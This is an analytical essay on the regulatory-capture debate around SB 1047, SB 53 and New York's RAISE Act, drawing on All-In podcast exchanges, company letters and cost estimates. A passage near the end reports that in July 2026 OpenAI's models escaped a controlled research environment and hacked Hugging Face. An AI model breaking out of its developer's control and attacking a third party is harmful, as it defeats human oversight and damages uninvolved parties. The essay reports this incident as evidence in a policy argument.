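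The exemption could have helped latecomers. Under the June draft, a developer could claim it for a model no more capable than one that already had it. If OpenAI had shown that a certain level of capability was safe, a smaller rival could have relied on that finding. That summer, an analysis for the California Assembly proposed dropping the exemption, and the final bill does not include it. Small companies needed it less after legislators added the $100 million test in June, but a well-funded challenger to OpenAI might still have benefited from it.

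| Provision | Drafts of May and June 2024 | Bill as passed |
|---|---|---|
| New models covered | Over 10^26 operations; until June, also models expected to perform as well as one trained with that much computation in 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million |
| Main legal standard | Reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, then reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Compliance papers | To the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury | To the attorney general, over a senior officer's signature |
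| State guidance and industry practice | Developers must implement them | Developers must consider them |
| Outside audits | As appropriate | Every year from 2026 |

The August amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and the threat of perjury, and introduced the reasonable care standard. They also added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning and limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. But the final text was stricter on audits, starting them in 2026 instead of 2028, the date proposed in the Assembly analysis.

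### Altman on the show

In All-In's *In conversation with Sam Altman* (10 May 2024), the hosts spent about eight minutes of an hour-long interview on regulation. Automatic transcripts label the speakers by number or not at all, but the hosts call on one another often enough to make clear who is talking.

The hosts had already approached the subject from the commercial side. Sacks said that Meta's open model Llama 3 had come pretty close to GPT-4 and asked how OpenAI could stay ahead of open source. Altman replied that OpenAI's aim was to build a useful product around its models, not to have the smartest set of weights. If so, OpenAI had less to fear from free models than Gurley had supposed, although a chief executive would have been unlikely to admit that his company was about to lose its advantage. Calacanis asked why OpenAI had first called its technology too important for one company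 to own and later called it too dangerous to share. He mentioned the "cynical" reading, that the move was about money. Altman talked about giving people a free version of ChatGPT and did not say that danger had been the reason.

Palihapitiya opened the discussion of the law by asking what people meant by regulating AI, and Friedberg asked for a comment on California. Altman said he was concerned by most of the state's proposals he had seen and was afraid of every state making its own rules. He wanted an international agency to test the most powerful systems, as the world oversees nuclear weapons, because he expected them to become capable of serious global harm in the "not super distant future". He gave no date, but said he did not mean decades and decades.

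Calacanis then raised regulatory capture. He told Altman that critics thought OpenAI had the resources to lobby and deal with regulators while startups did not, and he credited the point to Gurley's talk. Altman said he would be happy with a rule that applied only to models trained on computers costing more than $10 billion, or even $100 billion. He didn't think this would burden startups.

He was almost certainly right about startups, but these are very high figures. Altman was pricing the whole computer, whereas California's bill came to price the computation in a single training run. To compare them, suppose that a $10 billion computer lasts four years and that a developer uses all of it for three months. The run takes up 3 of the machine's 48 months, so its share of the cost is

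$10 billion × 3/48 = $625 million.

On these assumptions, and leaving out electricity and staff, Altman's lower figure was about six times California's $100 million and his higher figure about sixty times. Probably no model that OpenAI had released by then would have met either test. In 2023 he had asked the Senate for a licensing requirement that would cover his own company, but the threshold he proposed on the podcast would have exempted OpenAI too, at least for a while.

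He was also less consistent than the figures suggest. A few minutes later he described the models that needed testing by what they could do, such as improving themselves or designing and deploying a biological weapon on their own. A startup might one day build such a model for far less than $10 billion, and a rule based on capability would then cover it, while a rule based on the price of the computer would not.

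Altman volunteered that regulatory capture had gone very badly in other industries and that he was nervous about overreach. He thought governments could get AI wrong by doing even a little too much, or by doing too little. This view is reasonable, but Calacanis could not tell from it whether OpenAI would support any particular bill.

In the interview, Sacks did not press the charge of regulatory capture he had made against Altman a year earlier, and he did not discuss California's bill. When Calacanis offered him the next question, he let Palihapitiya go first. He was more interested in the directors who had dismissed Altman, and asked whether those from nonprofits had a culture clash with those who knew startups. Altman said that he strongly disagreed with the directors' decision but had never doubted their integrity or their commitment to safe AI. After he left, the hosts discussed what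 they had learned from him but did not return to regulation.

### Friedberg's account of the bill

Friedberg made the strongest objection. He told Altman that California's bill, along with some federal proposals, would have the government audit a model, including its parameters, and "then you need their check mark in order to deploy it". He said governments had never had such a right to examine companies' code and trade secrets.

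The claim about approval does not match the bill. In the drafts before and after the interview, developers certified their own compliance and the state office reviewed the certificates. The final text let a company release a model without official approval and file its compliance statement up to 30 days later, though the attorney general could sue the company.

Friedberg may have been conflating several proposals. His description much better fits the framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published in September 2023, which called for an independent body to license powerful models. An investor who read the California draft could also understandably have felt that it amounted to needing permission. An executive who had to certify under penalty of perjury, following guidance from a state office, might well have called that office before releasing anything. Still, asking for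 reassurance is different from needing a licence, and the August amendments removed both the office and the penalty of perjury.

He was partly right about audits. The June draft required developers to conduct audits, "including through third parties as appropriate", and the final bill made an outside audit compulsory. But the developer would have hired a private firm to check whether it had met its duties. The bill did not require officials to read a model's weights, and they would not have learned much from doing so, because a large model has many billions of these numbers and their meaning is mostly obscure.

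His worry about trade secrets also had some merit. A safety protocol could reveal how a company trains and protects its models, and the attorney general could demand the full text. The final bill allowed companies to remove trade secrets from the published version and exempted the attorney general's copies from public-records requests. The remaining risk was a leak from the attorney general's office. The company with the most valuable secrets would have had the most to lose from a leak, so it is hard to see how this risk would have helped the leading companies.

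Friedberg's third complaint was that none of the text would make sense in a year. Altman agreed, and said this was why he had always preferred an agency to detailed rules in a statute. The final bill partly met this objection by requiring yearly updates to the computing thresholds and the official guidance. But an agency that can update a rule can also tighten it, which is what Sacks had feared about licensing. Critics could fairly object to a fixed number or to an official who can change it, but it is harder to object to both. Fixing the $100 million figure while letting the computing threshold change was a sensible compromise.

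Altman then compared the testing he wanted to aircraft certification, in which a new plane must pass safety tests, and contrasted it with reading all of a company's code. Friedberg saw the difference between examining a model's output and examining its insides, and asked how to make the first kind of testing happen. But a manufacturer cannot put a new airliner into service until the government certifies it. SB 1047 required companies to test what their models could do, but let them run the tests themselves and did not require a state certificate. The bill the two men objected to was therefore milder than the aircraft certification they used as a good example.

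Palihapitiya asked about a technical solution. He pointed out that Meta had let Llama develop freely and supplied a separate program, Llama Guard, to screen its inputs and outputs. Altman thought there were many safe ways to release models at GPT-4's level, which he didn't think posed a risk of catastrophe. For a more dangerous open model, a separate filter would be weak protection, because anyone who downloads the model can leave the filter out.

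### Startups and open models

Calacanis's concern for startups was better founded in May than by the end of the summer. Until June, the bill also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Critics of licensing had predicted this kind of creeping threshold, which could in time have reached companies with modest budgets. The June amendments deleted this provision and added the $100 million test.

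After that, the bill posed little direct threat to all but a few startups. MPT-7B had cost one five-hundredth of the new limit, and a $1 million audit would have added at most 1 percent to the computing cost of a new model that SB 1047 covered. The exceptions were startups with enough money to compete with OpenAI at its own scale, which would have had the same duties as OpenAI but fewer lawyers and a shorter record of safety work. The final bill also included, as one factor for courts to consider, how a company's protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. This was milder than the June requirement to implement industry practice, but it would still have given the leading developers' practices some legal weight.

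Palihapitiya's forecast makes it harder to blame regulation for concentration at that level. In the discussion after the interview, he predicted that OpenAI would be one of four major companies that mattered in the field. He expected the models to become roughly alike and the money to come from what surrounds them, such as the infrastructure customers need to run them, and he did not cite any law as a reason for his prediction.

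The hosts' case against the final bill was strongest on open models. A startup that could never afford to train a covered model might still depend on one that Meta gave away. The bill would have required Meta to take reasonable care that neither the model nor other people's modified versions of it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But a company that has published a model's weights can't watch for misuse or cut off a customer, as it could if it kept the model on its own computers. If Meta's lawyers had decided that releasing the weights was too risky, startups would have lost a free supplier and OpenAI would have lost a competitor, even though no startup had broken any rule.

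The bill made some allowance for this. Developers had to be able to shut down only the copies of a model that they controlled, so Meta would not have had to recall anything. The bill required developers to take reasonable care, which would not have made them liable for every crime committed with a model they had published. It would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's regulations, with one seat for a member of the open-source community. Board members could not have a financial interest in any company the board regulated. This was a useful precaution against capture, but it would have been awkward to apply to the seat reserved for the AI industry, where employees usually own shares.

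The open models of 2024 were also smaller than the debate might suggest. Meta said that it had trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, and the larger version that it had released by the time of the interview had 70 billion parameters. The usual formula gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations,

or about a sixteenth of the threshold. Llama 3.1, which came out in July with 405 billion parameters, took roughly 4 × 10^25 operations and was still well below it. So the bill would not have covered the models that startups were actually downloading. The danger was to later and larger ones, and it depended on how cautious Meta's lawyers turned out to be.

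Friedberg's exasperation with the drafting was also partly fair. The final bill was meant to keep the original developer responsible for copies that other people had modified slightly. But it counted a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" only if someone had spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. Read literally, this excluded a copy fine-tuned for $10,000, although cheap fine-tuning is one of the easiest ways to remove a model's safeguards. This looks like a drafting error, which is surprising in a bill that had been through ten rounds of amendment.

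### The votes and the veto

SB 1047 passed its final votes 48 to 16 in the Assembly on 28 August and 30 to 9 in the Senate the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, called the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz's campaign to defeat the bill a "winning crusade". The campaign succeeded on 29 September, when Newsom vetoed the bill.

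Calacanis discussed the veto two days later on his other podcast. The notes to This Week in Startups' *The AI Supercycle, California's AI Safety Bill Vetoed* (2024) list a detailed discussion of the bill with his co-host, Alex Wilhelm, and link to posts by Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz and Andrew Ng, both of whom had opposed it. The links show whose reactions the two were looking at, but not what Calacanis thought. The episode's first sponsor was Vanta, which helps startups with security compliance and advertised that they could comply without losing business. Startups can buy help with paperwork, which reduces but doesn't remove the advantage of having a large legal department.

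Newsom's reasons for vetoing the bill mostly differed from the hosts' objections. The law firm Foley (2024) singled out his concern about which models the bill covered. In his veto message, Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large system. He did say that the bill might hold back innovation and that rules had to adapt to a young technology, which is close to what Friedberg had told Altman. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not argue that the bill would protect incumbents.

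Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as the hosts wanted, but his reasons should have worried them. The $100 million threshold was the main thing keeping the bill from applying to the startups they invested in, and Newsom thought it was a mistake to focus only on models above it. A bill that followed his reasoning could have put safety duties on much smaller companies.

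## How safety advocates and AI companies answer the charge

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer, helped write SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the campaigning arm of the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction. In August 2024, the careers organization 80,000 Hours, which has roots in effective altruism, asked him on its podcast about the charge that the bill was regulatory capture. Calvin pointed to the bill's $100 million threshold and said that a company spending that much on one model is no "mom-and-pop corner store" and can afford to test it.

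His answer was about what the bill would do, but much of the charge is about why people want such bills. The dispute mixes three questions: whether the risk is real, whether the people who warn of it believe what they say, and whether their rules would favour incumbents. A person can answer yes to one and no to another. LeCun thinks those who warn of the danger greatly exaggerate it, however sincere they are. Calvin takes the danger seriously enough to legislate and thinks his bill spared small companies.

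Sacks has been milder in discussion than in his slogans. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). But in the All-In Podcast's 31 May episode that year, *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*, he acknowledged "some nonzero risk" of a superintelligence beyond human control and said he thought about it all the time. He put the chance of China winning the AI race at perhaps 30 percent and the chance of losing control much lower. Palihapitiya asked whether Anthropic's people believed in the danger only while raising money, and someone replied, "I think they believe it all the time". The automatic transcript attributes the reply to Sacks, but several people were talking at once.

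If the line is Sacks's, proof that the fear is sincere does little to weaken his argument, which then depends on how large the risk is and what the rules would do. Such proof is a stronger answer to Palihapitiya and to anyone who thinks the companies invented the fear.

### Fears older than the companies

In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote two blog posts about superhuman machine intelligence. He called its development "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and wanted governments to regulate it through a new agency. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain point, they might have to work only on computers cut off from any network and let outsiders review their code. Altman was therefore asking for an agency eight years before the Senate hearing, when he had no lead in AI to protect.

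The posts also offer some support for Sacks's argument. Altman wrote that in an ideal world, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the ...". Within a few months he proposed to Musk that they start their own lab, since someone was going to build AI and it shouldn't be Google. In a June 2015 email that The Decoder reproduces, he suggested holding back a letter on regulation until the lab was under way, then releasing it with a message about "what sort of constraints the world needs for safety". This plan timed a safety warning around the lab's launch, and the podcast's hosts would later suspect Anthropic of similar timing.

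Private emails are usually better evidence of sincerity than speeches, but Altman had a motive to echo Musk's fear of AI, because Musk was rich and Altman wanted his support. A later email, from 2017, is more convincing. In it, OpenAI's co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that his plans for the company could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", an AI better than humans at most things. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that Musk grew frustrated after they objected. Sutskever and Brockman were risking the goodwill of an important backer, which would be a strange thing to do just for marketing.

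There was little money in warning about AI in 2015. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of two of the main institutes in the field at about $1 million each. A person could still both fear AI and take a commercial interest in it. Altman joked that year that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies", according to Galef's *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (2015).

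People also worried about open models before any lab needed protection from them. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it promised to spread AI as widely as possible. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) criticized OpenAI for planning to share too much. The blog's author, who had no closed model to sell, compared the plan to a story in which intellectual and financial elites send every household instructions for a homemade nuclear bomb, and both hemispheres blow up within a week.

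Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, read drafts of Altman's 2015 posts, and Altman singled him out for thanks. In 2016, five years before Anthropic's founding, Amodei was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems might cause unintended harm.

This history disproves the idea that the labs made up the danger once they had products to defend, but it is much weaker evidence of what they want now. Altman thought in 2015 that the dangerous systems were probably decades away, so his belief required little sacrifice. A founder can also continue to fear AI while choosing policies that benefit his company.

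### People with no lab to protect

Geoffrey Hinton gave the best-known reply of this kind. In October 2023 he called Andrew Ng's charge against the large technology companies a conspiracy theory and, Business Insider reported, cited his own departure from Google as evidence against it: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat."

Hinton has since given a less heroic account of why he left. In Storyboard18's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton slams Big Tech for downplaying existential risks*, he calls it "a myth" that he left in order to tell the truth. He explains that he was 75 and could no longer program well, and that leaving let him talk about the risks more freely. He adds that nobody can take a company's money without being influenced by it. This account weakens his 2023 tweet a little, but he is no less independent, and his remark about money counts against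 the lab chiefs who share his fears.

Fortune reports that Geoffrey Hinton sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity once it becomes superintelligent. He has made money from the industry himself, having sold his company to Google, which Fortune notes he left ten years later. But it is hard to see how he would profit from a licence for OpenAI.

Yoshua Bengio also did much of the early work on modern AI. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says that he had read books about AI safety but did not take the arguments seriously until ChatGPT came out and he thought about his children and grandchild. He now promotes his own approach, which starts from AI that does not act as an agent. He therefore has an interest in advancing that research, but a licensing requirement that put startups out of business would not serve it.

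Opponents of regulation face the charge of self-interest too. Bengio writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that powerful lobbies are working against regulation. Rosenblatt (2024), in *Yoshua Bengio*, quotes the same essay on the money at stake, which some estimates put in the quadrillions of dollars. Sums that large give people a reason to dismiss a danger as well as to exaggerate it.

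Neuron Makers' *The Warning* presents the one-sentence statement of May 2023 as a warning from the people who built AI. The statement is mixed evidence that safety advocates are independent of the AI companies, because lab chiefs signed it alongside university researchers. Only the university researchers' signatures support that claim.

On the May 2025 show, Calacanis suggested that companies hoping to be among a few winners were using "useful idiots" who sincerely believed in the cause. These believers are the Baptists in Yandle's theory, so examples of honest professors can't refute the argument. But accepting their sincerity means dropping the claim that the fear is fake, which leaves only a claim about who would gain from the rules.

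### Do Anthropic's warnings follow its fundraising?

On the same show, Palihapitiya made the more specific accusation that Anthropic's safety warnings tended to coincide with "key fundraising moments". He argued that Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to find an angle that attracts investors. He called this smart. He gave no dates, and his only evidence was that anyone who asked a language model would be told the claim was "relatively accurate".

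Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding* dates Anthropic's Series E round to March 2025, at a valuation of $61.5 billion. Anthropic (2025) announced Series F on 2 September 2025, GIC (2026) announced Series G on 12 February 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced Series H on 28 May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion. These dates can be compared with those of three prominent warnings or calls for action from the same period.

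| Warning or call for action | Nearest announced round | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's forecast of heavy white-collar job losses, in the news on 28 May 2025 | Series E, March 2025 | Two to three months after |
| A post by Anthropic's Jack Clark, which Sacks attacked on 14 October 2025 | Series F, 2 September 2025 | About six weeks after |
| Amodei's essay "Policy on the AI Exponential", June 2026 | Series H, 28 May 2026 | About two weeks after |

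The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) had discussed the last of these, an essay by Amodei, by 11 June. In it, Amodei compares policymakers to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

The gaps look suggestive until one asks how often a date picked at random would do as well. Take the 395 days from 1 June 2025, just after Palihapitiya spoke, to 30 June 2026. Count each day within six weeks of a funding announcement, before or after. Series F and Series G account for 85 days each, and Series H for 76, because the period ends before its six weeks are up. The share is

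(85 + 85 + 76) ÷ 395 ≈ 62 percent.

Two dates chosen at random would therefore both fall near a funding round about 39 percent of the time (0.62 × 0.62), so it is unsurprising that Clark's post and Amodei's essay both did. The job-loss forecast that prompted Palihapitiya's remark falls outside the six weeks.

This is a rough check with serious limits. Companies negotiate with investors for weeks or months before announcing a deal, so the announcement may be the wrong date to use. Three warnings are also far too few, and all three are ones that critics or reporters noticed. A proper test would list every public warning by Anthropic and check whether they cluster around fundraising more than around new models or pending laws. Even a strong pattern would not show that the company was lying, since a company can choose when to issue a warning it believes.

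The evidence on whether such messages please investors is mixed. Anthropic's Series H announcement lists safety research among the uses of the money, so safety is part of the pitch. A forecast that AI will do half of all entry-level office work also implies a very large market. But the quarrels that follow can frighten investors. 404 Media read a conciliatory statement by Amodei in October 2025 as an attempt to calm investors who were watching Sacks. A year later, Bonifacic (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* that the documents for Anthropic's planned share sale showed a company rightly worried about its regulatory future.

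The timing of the Series H round also counts against Palihapitiya's theory. The round came two days after a Fortune article of 26 May 2026, linked in the All-In Podcast's late May show notes, about Altman and Amodei walking back their predictions of mass job losses. A critic could reply that a company close to selling shares to the public wants to sound reassuring, but a theory that treats both alarm and reassurance before a funding round as suspicious no longer predicts anything.

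### Rules the labs would not choose

Calvin told 80,000 Hours that many people in AI safety wanted something stronger than SB 1047. He mentioned licensing, government-run testing, and strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The bill contained none of these measures, and people working for the labs would be unlikely to ask for them.

But stronger rules are not always worse for the labs. Licensing is on Calvin's list, and Sacks expected it to protect them. Strict liability is a better example of a strong rule that would burden the labs. Its cost depends on the harm a model causes rather than on a fixed amount of paperwork, so most of it should fall on companies with the most capable and widely used models. However, a small publisher of open weights could still be liable for copies it had no way to control.

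The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 would have most clearly hurt the leader, OpenAI, which could not have trained anything stronger than GPT-4 while its competitors kept catching up. In autumn 2023, Musk, who had signed the letter calling for the pause, said the danger came from computing clusters costing billions and "not some startup in a garage", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. He had by then founded a competitor to OpenAI, so he too had an interest in slowing it.

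Legislators may pass something different from what advocates ask for, and this gives Sacks one of his best answers. Companies, like Yandle's bootleggers, care about a rule's terms, and they can shape a rule that other people requested in good faith. Calvin conceded much of this, telling the podcast that when executives say they want regulation, they often mean that the government should "mandate for the rest of the industry what I am doing now". According to Longterm Wiki, a 2025 paper in the journal *AI & Society* argues that AI safety rules are particularly vulnerable to capture by powerful incumbents.

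Anthropic, a leading lab, influenced the text of SB 1047, but its influence is poor evidence of a plan to keep out startups. The company asked for a series of amendments, and Calvin said that legislators adopted a good fraction of them in some form. It argued against the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state office that was the part of the bill most like the licensing agency Sacks feared. Legislators dropped the division, partly to save money.

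### When motive matters

Advocates often say that a proposal should be judged on its content, regardless of who gains from it. Amodei told his critics in August 2026 that everything depends on what the regulation consists of. This is clearly sound logic, because a $100 million threshold exempts the same companies whatever its proposer's motives.

When a lab reports that an unreleased model could help make a weapon, outsiders usually cannot repeat the test, so they have good reason to ask what the lab gains by saying so. Sacks made this kind of objection on the May 2025 show. He said that an early demonstration of the bioweapon risk, which he linked to Anthropic, had helped bring about the first international AI safety summit and later turned out to be untrue. He named no source for the claim that it was untrue. But the proper response to such a doubt is independent testing, and SB 1047 would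 have required outside audits.

In the same conversation Palihapitiya called current AI "an exceptionally good autocomplete" and asked whether people should fear that or government overregulation. Some of the evidence of danger now comes from a real incident. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* The break-in shows that models can act outside their developer's control and harm a third party, one of the risks SB 1047 told developers to prepare for, though it does not show that extinction is likely.

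Calvin thought that a rule based on testing and liability should appeal even to people who doubt the danger, because if the tests find nothing and no harm follows, the company is fine. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that the tests cost money either way. Calvin put that cost at a single-digit percentage of the cost of training, or up to $9 million on a $100 million model, and compared it to insuring a house that will probably not burn down. Such insurance is well worth buying if the chance of catastrophe is a few percent, but not if it is one in a billion, so nobody can judge the rule without some view of the danger, even if its sponsors are honest.

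Kahn accepts that big companies can probably comply more easily but still defends regulation, comparing it to food safety rules. Large chains cope with those rules more easily than family restaurants do, but the rules still serve the public, and San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is evidence against the claim that regulation always kills competition, but it is less reassuring about frontier AI, where a new entrant must spend a fortune on computing power before it faces any inspection.

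## Whether safety rules favour the largest companies

If Sacks is right, the leading AI companies should support safety rules and their smaller rivals should oppose them. Those rivals should also become less competitive once a rule takes effect. Defenders of the rules expect the largest developers to resist, because the duties fall on them, and expect startups below the coverage threshold to barely notice.

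It is too early to tell whether state AI safety laws have favoured the largest companies. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's narrower replacement has applied only since January 2026, and New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. For now, the evidence comes mostly from companies' positions on these bills and from cost calculations, with some from an older European law.

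It is unclear which AI companies count as incumbents. Meta is one of the largest companies in the world, but in 2024 it was behind OpenAI in AI and was giving its models away. Anthropic was three years old. According to Fortune's (2024) coverage of SB 1047, people worried about regulatory capture expected OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta to benefit, so it is fair to test the argument against those five companies.

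### Who supported SB 1047

OpenAI should have had the most to gain from the bill. But on 21 August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Scott Wiener to oppose the bill. OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because the harms in question bear on national security and a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly true, because although Kwon objected to giving enforcement to California's attorney general and a state board, he did not say that the tests or the safety plans would cost too much. He instead endorsed three bills in Congress, which would have backed a federal AI safety institute, shared computing for researchers,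 and AI education and, as he described them, would have put no duty on OpenAI.

Google and Meta had also written to Wiener with concerns, ThePrint reported. In its letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of unrealistic obligations on open-source providers. Meta added that the bill would discourage small businesses and startups. But Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building its own frontier models, called the decision a "tough call" in a post on 26 August and said California should probably pass the bill.

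The most detailed objection on behalf of startups came from Andreessen Horowitz, an investor that had stakes in nearly 100 companies developing AI. Its chief legal officer wrote to Wiener on 2 August, before the last round of amendments. Four claims in the letter (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024) concern the size of the companies affected, and they vary in quality.

The firm called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because several of its startups had raised more than that to pay for training. But the bill counted only the cost of the computing used to train a single model, while a startup's funding also has to cover failed experiments and salaries. A company that spends $100 million on one training run is large by most standards, even if it is smaller than Google.

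Andreessen Horowitz also warned that more and more models would exceed the bill's computing limit, since the computation used in training was growing 4.1-fold a year. It counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, up from none sixteen months earlier. But that figure was the bill's limit for fine-tuning somebody else's covered model, and the limit for new models was more than three times higher. The growth rate also describes the largest models, whose budgets were growing too, so it is weak evidence about a startup with $5 million to spend.

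The firm had a better case on modified models. The early August text set no minimum for some modified copies of a covered model, so a startup that adapted an open model might have taken on legal duties without training a large model itself. The later amendments mostly fixed this by adding the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

Finally, the firm claimed that certification would concentrate the market because large companies have "armies of lawyers" while startups must hire expensive outside counsel. This is the simplest version of the incumbent-protection argument, and it is sound but incomplete. The supporting footnote is odd, since it cites an article about OpenAI's losses to show that even well-funded startups have little money left for lawyers.

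Groups with less money at stake shared the worry about concentration. In its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), Mozilla said the AI industry was already consolidating around a few large companies and warned that the bill would further the trend. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) said in a joint letter that they supported the bill's goals but wanted changes to protect open-source developers. Hugging Face distributes open models, so it also had a business interest. But CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, joined other business groups in arguing that the bill's effects went "far beyond 'Big Tech'". The incumbents' lobbyists were using the case for small companies to try to defeat a bill that, if safety rules protect incumbents, should have helped their members.

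### What Anthropic said

Sacks accuses Anthropic more often than any other company. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that Anthropic had "announced its support" for the amended bill, but the company was more guarded in its own letters.

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it did not support the bill as written, and promised support only if legislators made all of its proposed changes. They made some, and on 21 August Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the result was about halfway between the original and what Anthropic had wanted. In a widely quoted sentence, he wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but his next sentence began "However, we are not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). He then listed pros and cons. His assessment was favourable, but he did not endorse the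 bill or ask Newsom to sign it.

Amodei also told Newsom that the bill would affect Anthropic and other large labs while largely exempting smaller players. Anthropic's requests in its July letter are better evidence than this assurance, which a critic could discount as coming from an interested party. A company trying to shut out competitors would want the law to cover more firms over time, but Anthropic wanted the state to have the power to raise the threshold so that the law would cover fewer models. It also opposed the Frontier Model Division, partly because it thought an agency with such wide latitude might end up harming startups and independent developers.

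Other requests look more self-interested. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024), legislators had expanded the bill's whistleblower protections after a committee recommendation in June. Anthropic asked to narrow these protections and exclude contractors. It also wanted to delete a section on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models. Anthropic correctly called this section unrelated to safety, but uniform prices would plausibly have helped small customers who cannot negotiate discounts. These changes would have made life easier for Anthropic, and most would also have helped any other covered company.

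| Company or group | Position on SB 1047 | Likely to train a covered model? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Yes |
| Google | Concerned | Yes |
| Meta | Concerned, especially about open models | Yes |
| Anthropic | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs, but "not certain" | Yes |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "Probably" pass it | Yes |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Only through its best-funded companies |
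| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | Wanted changes to protect open source | Unlikely |

Four of the five companies on Fortune's list appear in the table, and none of the four gave the bill unqualified support. Musk, who was trying to catch up with the leaders, backed it more clearly than any other developer. This counts against the simplest version of Sacks's prediction.

### California and New York in 2025

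Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It is much lighter than SB 1047. It applies to anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model, but the main duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, then follow it. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must publish a short report on each new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Both groups must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

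To meet opposition, legislators dropped independent audits, cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

Anthropic endorsed this bill outright on 8 September 2025. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic (2025) wrote that the requirements would formalize what it and many other frontier companies already did, and would create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional".

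OpenAI lobbied against SB 53. In August its chief global affairs officer had offered Newsom an alternative. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced it would sign the code and was already working with the agency. PYMNTS notes that OpenAI had earlier lobbied in Brussels to weaken the code. Lehane also asked the state to exempt startups from requirements that "larger companies are in a better position to bear". So OpenAI accepts Sacks's premise about fixed costs and has used it to argue for less regulation.

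New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It was mainly a transparency bill, but Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* calls it arguably more ambitious than California's. According to National Law Review, Tech:NYC, a trade group that represents Google and Meta, urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. The bill's author, Alex Bores, said that Andreessen Horowitz had been calling legislators to rally opposition. The startup group Engine and the Computer & Communications Industry Association both signed *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation*, investors warned that the bill's annual audits threatened a city with over 2,000 AI startups, but few of those startups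 could have afforded to train a frontier model.

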